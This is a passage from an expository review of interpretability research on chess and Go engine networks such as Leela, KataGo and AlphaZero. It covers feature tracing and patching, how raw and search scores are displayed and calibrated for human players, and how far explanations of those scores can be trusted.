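Look-ahead doesn't guarantee that the network chooses the right move. Sandmann and colleagues found the same signs of look-ahead in puzzles where Leela's last layers override the solution. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, even though the policy head chose a different first move.

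### Replacing parts of Leela with readable features

Patching finds important squares, but it doesn't say what the numbers on them mean. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to make the whole network readable. They studied BT4, a newer and larger Leela network, and trained a sparse substitute for every MLP and every attention step, 30 parts in all. For an MLP, the substitute calculates

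z = TopK(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

Here x is the list of numbers that enters the MLP for one square, and z lists the activity of 16,384 features. TopK keeps the 30 largest and sets the rest to zero. The second line turns those 30 numbers into ŷ, an estimate of the MLP's output. W_E, b_E, W_D and b_D are learned during training. The attention substitutes work similarly, but they also show which squares each feature draws information from.

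Some features have an obvious meaning, such as one in the first layer that was active only on the opponent's knights. Tactical features fit their descriptions less exactly. One was for checkmate threats by the opponent's queen, and 67% of its activity matched the researchers' rule.

Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored features and ordinary neurons from 1 to 5 for consistency and complexity. A feature is consistent if it seems to respond to the same thing each time, and complex if that thing is sophisticated.

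| Type | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| MLP features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Attention features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The players found the features much easier to understand than neurons. But three people's ratings of consistency don't show that their interpretations are right, and the low complexity scores suggest that many of the readable features are simple.

Two features in the last layer mark high and low scores, one for predicted values above 0.8 and the other for those below −0.8. When the high-value feature was active, the value was above 0.8 in 89.9% of positions, but the feature was active in only 41.6% of all positions with values that high. For the low-value feature, the corresponding figures were 83.1% and 77.7%.

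These two features represent the score but don't explain how the network computes it. They would be a useful starting point, since one could look for the earlier features that activate them. Lin and colleagues traced move probabilities instead of scores, and their interventions don't test whether switching off either feature changes the value head's output. Both features respond to positions that are nearly decided, so they may not help explain the scores of balanced ones.

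The substitutes lose part of the original computation. Each explains more than 60% of the variance in the output of the part it copies, with an average error below 30% of the output's size. The attention substitutes in the middle layers, where information travels between squares, are the least accurate. These figures describe each substitute separately, and the errors could accumulate if all 30 ran together. Lin and colleagues avoid much of this problem by leaving the original network in place and adding features to its activity or subtracting them from it.

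### One move, traced

In the position that Lin and colleagues examine most closely, White can give checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 solves 99.6% of one-move checkmates without search, but here its policy head gives the checkmate 28.8% and a pawn capture on g7 35.8%. The researchers changed features related to the checkmate and recorded its probability:

| Change | Probability of the checkmate |
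|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Stop three features from carrying the bishop's control of h7 | 23.4% |
| Subtract those three features at double strength | 0.7% |
| Mark h7 as defended by Black's rook | 9.3% |
| Remove White's g2 pawn from the board | 91.7% |
| Switch off the feature that detects the g2 pawn | 90.6% |

White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7, so information about the bishop should affect the probability. But cutting the three features' link to the bishop lowers it by only five percentage points. Lin and colleagues think features in several layers do the same job, so the network can work without some of them. The fall to 0.7% is weaker evidence than it looks, because subtracting a feature twice goes beyond removing it and may put the network in a state that no real position produces.

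The rook result is more informative because it indicates that the network uses the feature for the rook's defence to evaluate whether the capture is safe. Black's rook doesn't defend h7, and the feature is active on g7 instead. When the researchers copied its activity to h7, the checkmate became much less likely and several features for queen attacks weakened.

The pawn on g2 has nothing to do with the checkmate, yet the network finds the right move once the pawn is gone. Switching off one feature has almost the same effect as removing the pawn, which is good evidence that the feature carries the network's information about the pawn. Lin and colleagues suggest that with the pawn on the board, the network rates White's queen and king as safe and so puts less weight on acting at once. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because the interventions that bear on it had small effects compared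 with the 62-point rise to be explained. Weakening a feature connected with the queen's protection raised the checkmate's probability by 3.6 points, and copying a threat signal from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of the rival pawn capture by 3.2 points.

A trace of one move also covers little of what the network computes about a position. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 features that most influenced each of the two most probable moves. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, or 7% of the distinct features across both sets. The raw score could depend on features from both sets, or on others that affect neither move.

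### What does tying activity to squares add?

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe a transformer design for both Leela and Maia-3, a program that predicts human moves. Earlier Leela transformers already gave each square its own list of numbers. Chessformer also splits each attention score into two parts:

score(i, j) = (q_i · k_j)/√d + b_ij

The first term compares what the network has computed about squares i and j, using two lists of d numbers, q_i and k_j. The second is a bias the network derives from the whole position. In one example with a white rook on c1, the first term favours important pieces, the bias favours squares a rook's move away, and together they point to a pinned black knight on c5.

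To see whether this division is typical, Monroe and colleagues measured attention in Maia-3 on 30,000 positions. For a given square, the average correlation between positions was 0.77 for the biases and 0.23 for the first term. Between different squares in the same position, the correlations were 0.005 for the biases and 0.82 for the first term. The biases therefore seem to represent mostly geometry, and the first term mostly the state of the game.

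Monroe and colleagues also trained sparse features on Maia-3. Many of these features are active on the squares involved in forks, pins and other tactics. Some made no sense when the researchers looked only at whole positions, but became clear once they saw which square the feature was active on. The researchers call these results preliminary. The results describe when features are active, which is weaker evidence than changing the features and measuring the effect.

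Chessformer's design could make scores easier to trace because its value head begins by averaging the numbers for all 64 squares, and an average divides exactly into one contribution per square. Later steps complicate the division, and each square's numbers already include information from elsewhere on the board before the averaging. Maia-3's score predicts the results of human games, so explaining it wouldn't explain a score learned from self-play.

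### What would a full account of one score require?

A score is harder to trace than a move because the value head, which produces the score, uses every square. In BT4, by the last layer, nearly all the influence on a move's probability comes from its starting and destination squares, so a trace can begin there. In the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied, the value head reduces its data on each square to 32 numbers, combines the resulting 2,048 numbers into 128, and converts those into the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

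The first requirement is to measure the score itself. For a change to any part of the network,

effect on the score = v(original) − v(changed)

Leela can produce its value output in the same run as its move probabilities, and Jenner and colleagues have released their code, so repeating their patching experiments with scores should take little extra work. The effect of a patch would be the change in the raw score. For example, if patching one square lowers the score from +0.60 to +0.15, the effect is 0.45.

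The parts that researchers identify must also be enough to reproduce the score. To test this, researchers could keep those parts active, replace everything else with its average activity, and run the network again. If the score falls from +0.60 to +0.25, for example, they have missed something important. Adding up the effects of separate changes wouldn't reliably replace this test, because parts that do the same job, like the bishop features in BT4, can each look unimportant when removed alone.

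An explanation should also predict new results. If researchers claim that a bishop's control of h7 raises the score, they should be able to predict roughly how far the score falls when the bishop leaves that diagonal. An explanation fitted to one position afterwards can sound convincing and still be wrong, as the one about the g2 pawn may be.

Even this would explain only a raw score. A search score also depends on the policy head, so a full explanation of a search score would have to cover both the value head and the policy head.

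AlphaZero's chess network uses convolutions instead of attention heads, so the results for individual heads don't apply to it. Patching by square would still work, because its layers also keep separate numbers for each square. Its value head might be easier to study than Leela's, since it begins by reducing the numbers for each square to one. Anyone with access to the network could display those 64 numbers on a board.

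### Do separately trained networks work the same way inside?

No published study seems to have used patching or ablation to compare networks that differ only in their random seed. McGrath and colleagues used only probes to compare the internals of separate AlphaZero runs. Sandmann and colleagues found overridden solutions in several Leela networks of different sizes, but changed the internal activity of only one.

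Lin and colleagues traced what appears to be Jenner and colleagues' example, a knight sacrifice on g6, in BT4. They found that features for a rook attack were active on h4, the square of the later checkmate, and that other features carried this information to g6. Two Leela networks of different sizes therefore seem to represent the same future move on the same square, but this is only one puzzle. The two networks also may not be fully independent, because Leela networks often learn from games that other Leela networks played.

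Attention heads in different training runs can't be properly compared by matching their numbers. Swapping two heads within a layer, along with all their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, so any head in another run could do what L12H12 does. A head's importance can also change without retraining. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that takes a player's rating as part of its input. Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured the effect on moves where a knight attacks the king and queen together. As the rating rose, the average depth of the heads that mattered increased by 0.88 layers. Leela has no rating input, but the result is a reason to compare networks on identical inputs.

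Squares are the same in every network, so they are a better basis for comparison. Researchers could patch each square in turn and record the effect on the score, giving a map of 64 effects for each position and training run. Two runs might give a position the same score but have very different maps. An explanation of one run's score then wouldn't apply to the other's.

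## How can a person who relies on a score judge it and understand it?

Most people who analyse games with Leela or KataGo see a score next to a position but never look inside the network. They use the score to pick a move, rank several moves, read off a chance of winning, or learn why the position is good. A score can serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

In an invented example, a program scores three moves at +0.30, +0.10 and −0.20. If the right scores are +0.60, −0.10 and +0.20, the program picks the best move but puts the other two in the wrong order. If the right scores are +0.90, +0.70 and −0.60, the order is right but the numbers are far off. The program gives the first move an expected score of 65% when it should be 95%. Even if all three scores were correct, a person couldn't tell from them what is good about the first move.

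### Picking and ranking moves

A record of wins is direct evidence that a program picks good moves, because those moves won the games. It is weaker evidence about the program's ranking of the other moves, since the search spends little time on them. *Analysis Engine*, a guide to KataGo's output, includes a sample search of 500 visits in a position where Black is to move and losing:

| Move | Visits | Black's chance of winning | KataGo's rank |
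|---|---|---|---|
| Q5 | 495 | 13.3% | 1 |
| D4 | 2 | 6.3% | 2 |
| Q16 | 1 | 6.1% | 3 |
| D16 | 1 | 6.5% | 4 |

The figures for the last three moves come from one or two network evaluations each, so they are close to raw scores. KataGo ranks D16 last of the four, although D16's winning chance is slightly higher than those of D4 and Q16. The order matches the policy head's probabilities. To check whether D4 was a reasonable second choice, a person can play it on the board and let KataGo search from there.

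Chess programs have a similar trade-off. Stockfish can analyse several moves in full, but its official FAQ warns that this makes the engine worse at finding the best one, because the other moves take up part of the search.

### Pawns, percentages and whose games they describe

Chess programs traditionally display scores in pawns, so Leela has to convert its expected score E, which runs from 0 to 1. Chess for All Ages (2019), a blog, gives the formula that Leela used at one time:

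score in pawns = 2.907 × tan(3.096 × (E − 0.5))

On one scale, an expected score of 0.75 appeared as +2.84. In 2023, Leela Chess Zero added another scale, on which +1.00 means that White has a 50% chance of winning. If nearly all the other games are draws, White's expected score is also about 0.75, so the same forecast could appear as +2.84 on the first scale and +1.00 on the second.

Leela's developers chose the new scale to match Stockfish's. On that scale, +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong copy of Stockfish, in games with one minute per side plus 0.6 seconds a move, according to Stockfish's FAQ. Stockfish's developers refit the scale as the program changes. According to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), a refit on 1 September 2026 used 109 million positions from two million games. A position that used to show +0.78 now shows about +1.00, although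 Stockfish does not evaluate the position as any better for White.

The chess website Lichess converts Stockfish's score into a winning percentage with a different formula, which *LLM CHESS* (2025), a test of language models at chess, also uses. With c for the score in hundredths of a pawn, it is equivalent to

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × c))

For +1.00, Lichess's formula gives 59%, well below the roughly 75% on Stockfish's own scale. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, gives a likely reason: Lichess calibrated its formula on players rated 2300, and such players waste more advantages than Stockfish does. Changes to Stockfish's scale may also explain some of the gap.

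In Go, KataGo also reports points. In the sample search above, White leads by 8.2 points, meaning that the game would be even if White had 8.2 points fewer. KataGo's predicted margin for White if it plays both sides is higher, at 10.5 points, because it doesn't always play to maximise the margin. In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, a forum thread, someone who appears to be KataGo's developer favours displaying the lead, partly because different KataGo runs seem to be randomly more aggressive or more cautious by small amounts, which add up over a game. This impression isn't backed by measurements, but it suggests that the predicted margin depends on training history even when both runs show the same player ahead.

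### Do the chances hold for human players?

A forecast is calibrated if, for example, players average 70% from the positions where it gives them an expected score of 70%. Stockfish's and Leela's forecasts can be calibrated for the engines' own games and still mislead people about the games people play.

The difference is largest for draws. In the data for the September 2026 refit, Stockfish drew about 98% of its games from typical positions that it scored at 0.00. Park collected 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 scored within a tenth of a pawn of zero. Leela, searching 800 nodes, also scored all but one of them as equal. When people reached these positions on Lichess, they drew only 3.8% to 5.5% of the time, depending on their ratings.

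The expected score matched the results much better. Park compared the results from each position with what the players' ratings predicted, and the typical difference was only about two percentage points. But in 71 positions, the same side did better than predicted by at least five points in both of two groups of players with no accounts in common. The pattern appeared again in games from June 2026, eight months after the original data. At the positions with the largest differences, players on the side that did worse than expected also spent about two-thirds longer on their move.

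These positions may be harder for one side to play, but Park points out that people choose their openings, and those who choose a particular line may know it unusually well. Separating the two explanations would require assigning positions to players at random.

Equal positions are easy to forecast, since 50% is a reasonable guess for almost any pair of equal players. Advantages are harder, because the players have to turn them into wins. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, tested this with two copies of Stockfish limited to a rating of 1500, roughly that of a player just past the beginner stage. Keren used Stockfish's forecasts to decide when a strong helper should suggest a move. The decisions became much better after Keren refitted the forecasts to the results of these weaker games, separately for each move number. The refitted forecasts were closer to 50% at move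 5 than at move 30, when less of the game remained. The players were weakened engines, though, and people with the same rating may make different mistakes.

An advantage is also worth less if keeping it requires moves that are hard to find. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) measures how hard it is to find the line of best play behind an evaluation. For beginners and intermediate players, it stayed hard across a broad range of evaluations, so even a large advantage can be hard for them to use.

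Leela's users can enter both players' ratings, and the program adjusts its estimates of the chances of a win, draw or loss. The adjustment doesn't weaken the search, so Leela still finds combinations that those players would miss. The adjustment also originally relied on a rating model designed for engine matches that start from nearly decided positions. Lc0's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) explains that users had to enter 2750 and 2550 to simulate a 2700-rated player against a 2300-rated one. The next release corrected this problem.

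*Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games*, a post on Lichess, shows that setting the ratings to 2800 lowers the forecast chance of a draw, as one would expect. It does not show whether the adjusted chances fit real games better.

Since July 2024, KataGo has addressed this problem directly by offering a second network, trained on human games, that predicts moves and results for players of a chosen rank. However, *Analysis Engine* warns that this network's estimates of winning chances may be more biased than the main network's.

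### Warning signs of a wrong score

KataGo's network also predicts how far its own evaluation will be from what the search finds over the next few turns. KataGo's documentation describes the training target, which on a full-size board is roughly

(u − ū)², where ū = (1/6) × [Q₀ + (5/6)Q₁ + (5/6)²Q₂ + …]

Here u is the network's short-term forecast, and Q₀, Q₁, Q₂ and so on are the search scores now and on later turns, all from the same player's side. The first six terms have about two-thirds of the weight. During a search, KataGo gives less weight to evaluations with a large predicted error. This and another change to the search made KataGo about 75 Elo points stronger than the previous release.

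KataGo's developer looked at positions by hand and found that the predicted error is low in calm positions, jumps when a fight breaks out and falls once the fight is over. But the prediction estimates how far the network's score is from the search's score, not from the game-theoretic value. In the ring games, the search made the same mistake as the network until shortly before the capture. Training on such a game would teach KataGo to predict a small error for most of the game, even though the score was badly wrong.

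Users can also compare the raw score with the search score, since KataGo reports both. A gap between them can reveal an error in the raw score. *Diversifying AI* (2023) tested AlphaZero on Penrose puzzles, a set of unusually difficult chess positions. In one puzzle, the raw score indicated a win, and the search corrected it to a draw. In another, the raw score still indicated a win after losing moves, while the search score correctly showed a loss. A version of AlphaZero that had also trained on games starting from the puzzles gave correct raw scores, which is another case where the choice of training games changed the scores.

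An easier check is to run the same analysis twice. According to *Analysis Engine*, if users clear KataGo's stored evaluations before the second run, the network evaluates the board in newly chosen random orientations. If the score changes a lot, it has failed a consistency check.

Disagreement between networks could also be a warning sign. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, compared how a sample of Leela Zero-type networks scored one position on a seven-by-seven board. The estimated winning chances were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. A user with only one of those networks could have seen a confident forecast and had no reason to doubt it.

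SAI's own networks indicated that the position was uncertain. They produce two numbers, an estimated lead α and a measure β of how settled the game is, and calculate

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

where x is the number of bonus points the player receives. Suppose a player is one point ahead after counting the bonus. If β is 5, the chance of winning is 99%, and if β is 0.2, it is only 55%. The two numbers let a user distinguish a small but safe lead from a small lead in an unsettled game.

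No published study seems to measure how often disagreement between networks reveals a wrong score in chess or full-size Go. Agreement would be only weak evidence that a score is right, because separately trained networks can make the same errors, as they did in tic-tac-toe.

Search could also pass uncertainty back up the tree along with the scores. Oren, Spaan and Vadocz (2022) developed a method for this in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, and it made exploration more efficient. They tested it on writing short computer programs and on a standard exploration problem, neither of which has an opponent, so its value for judging chess or Go scores is unknown.

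### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it describes what the program computed. "White is better because Black's king is exposed" may be true and useful to a student even if the network's score depended on something else. Faithfulness matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the score. If the score depends on the exposed king, the user can check whether Black has an easy way to protect the king.

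Chess websites label some moves as mistakes or blunders. According to *LLM CHESS*, Lichess assigns these labels by applying fixed cut-offs to the drop in the player's winning percentage, so a label doesn't explain the score.

Saliency maps highlight the pieces or squares that most affect a program's output. Other tools produce commentary. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) mentions a system that learned to comment on moves from a large collection of forum posts, and DecodeChess, a product that derives explanations from an engine's search tree. A system that imitates forum posts can write what people usually write about similar positions without using the engine's reasons. The search tree is a better source because it contains the lines that led to the search score, but it doesn't explain why the network gave the positions at the ends of those lines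 their raw scores.

Schut and colleagues also cite criticism of saliency maps. People can interpret a map in ways that no test could disprove, and proofs show that some of these methods can give wrong answers. If players solve more puzzles with a map than without one, the map is useful, but it may still misrepresent what the score depends on. Checking this would require changing the highlighted pieces and seeing whether the score changes as the map predicts.

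### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that people don't have, then teach them to top players. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. The stronger version had presumably learned something there that the weaker one hadn't.

For each position, they compared the line that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines that it had rejected. They then looked for a list of numbers v, called a concept vector, by solving

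minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

Here z⁺(t) is the network's internal activity after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) is the activity at the same point in a rejected line. The solution is a pattern at least as strong throughout the preferred line as in the rejected ones. Plans that prevent something use the reversed inequality. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values, makes the vector sparse, like the probes.

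The researchers used two filters to find useful concepts, and fewer than 2% passed both. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier checkpoint that rarely chose the same moves as AlphaZero in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter kept a concept only if activity from AlphaZero's games reproduced its vector better than activity from human games did, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

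To check the method, the researchers made vectors for known strategic themes and added them to the network's activity. AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on those themes, so the vectors influenced its choice of moves. The researchers didn't measure the effect on its position scores.

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total. They first solved a set without help, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper doesn't identify the players in its results:

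| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the tests were small. The percentages are consistent with tests of 12 puzzles for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, who would then have solved just one more puzzle. Together, the players would have gone from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Luck alone would rarely produce such a gain if both sets of puzzles were equally hard, but the researchers say the difficulty may have varied.

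The study apparently had no control group, so the players may have learned something more general than the concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might expect more quiet and unusual moves. The researchers trained some of the student networks on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less and ruled out a similar explanation for those networks. The same comparison with people would show how much the particular concepts mattered.

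Whether a player picks AlphaZero's move is also an imperfect measure of understanding. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn advance but missed a queen move that was an important part of the plan. In other puzzles, players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, which counted as wrong.

The players' comments suggest that they understood some of the plans. In one position, AlphaZero moves its bishop to g5, lets Black chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to e3. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster explained that the detour provokes a pawn move that weakens Black's position. This is a good chess reason, and AlphaZero's lines support it, but nobody tested whether it is also what the network computed. The reason also explains the choice of a move, not the value head's score.

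### Does a user need an explanation?

A player arguably doesn't need an explanation to choose a move. Leela and KataGo play far better than any person, and more search corrects most of their errors. A user who doubts a move can play the alternative and see how the program answers. This often resolves the doubt without an explanation of how the network works, and a player who insisted on understanding every move first would reject many good ones.

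A record of wins is much weaker evidence about a particular score. The record averages over the positions the program reaches in its games, and KataGo built a superhuman record while misjudging rings of stones. People also tend to question a score when it surprises them, and surprising scores are more likely than others to be wrong. Suppose one score in 1,000 is badly wrong, and a strong player is surprised by all of those and by 1% of the correct ones. About one in eleven surprising scores is then badly wrong, even though 99.9% of all the program's scores are correct.

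In most such cases, a longer search is an easier remedy than an explanation. The ring positions are an exception, because even very long searches failed to correct some of those errors. A strong player who looks at the ring can often see that it has no escape. A faithful explanation would help there if it showed that KataGo's score depended on the ring being safe, because the player could then check that one assumption without judging the whole board.
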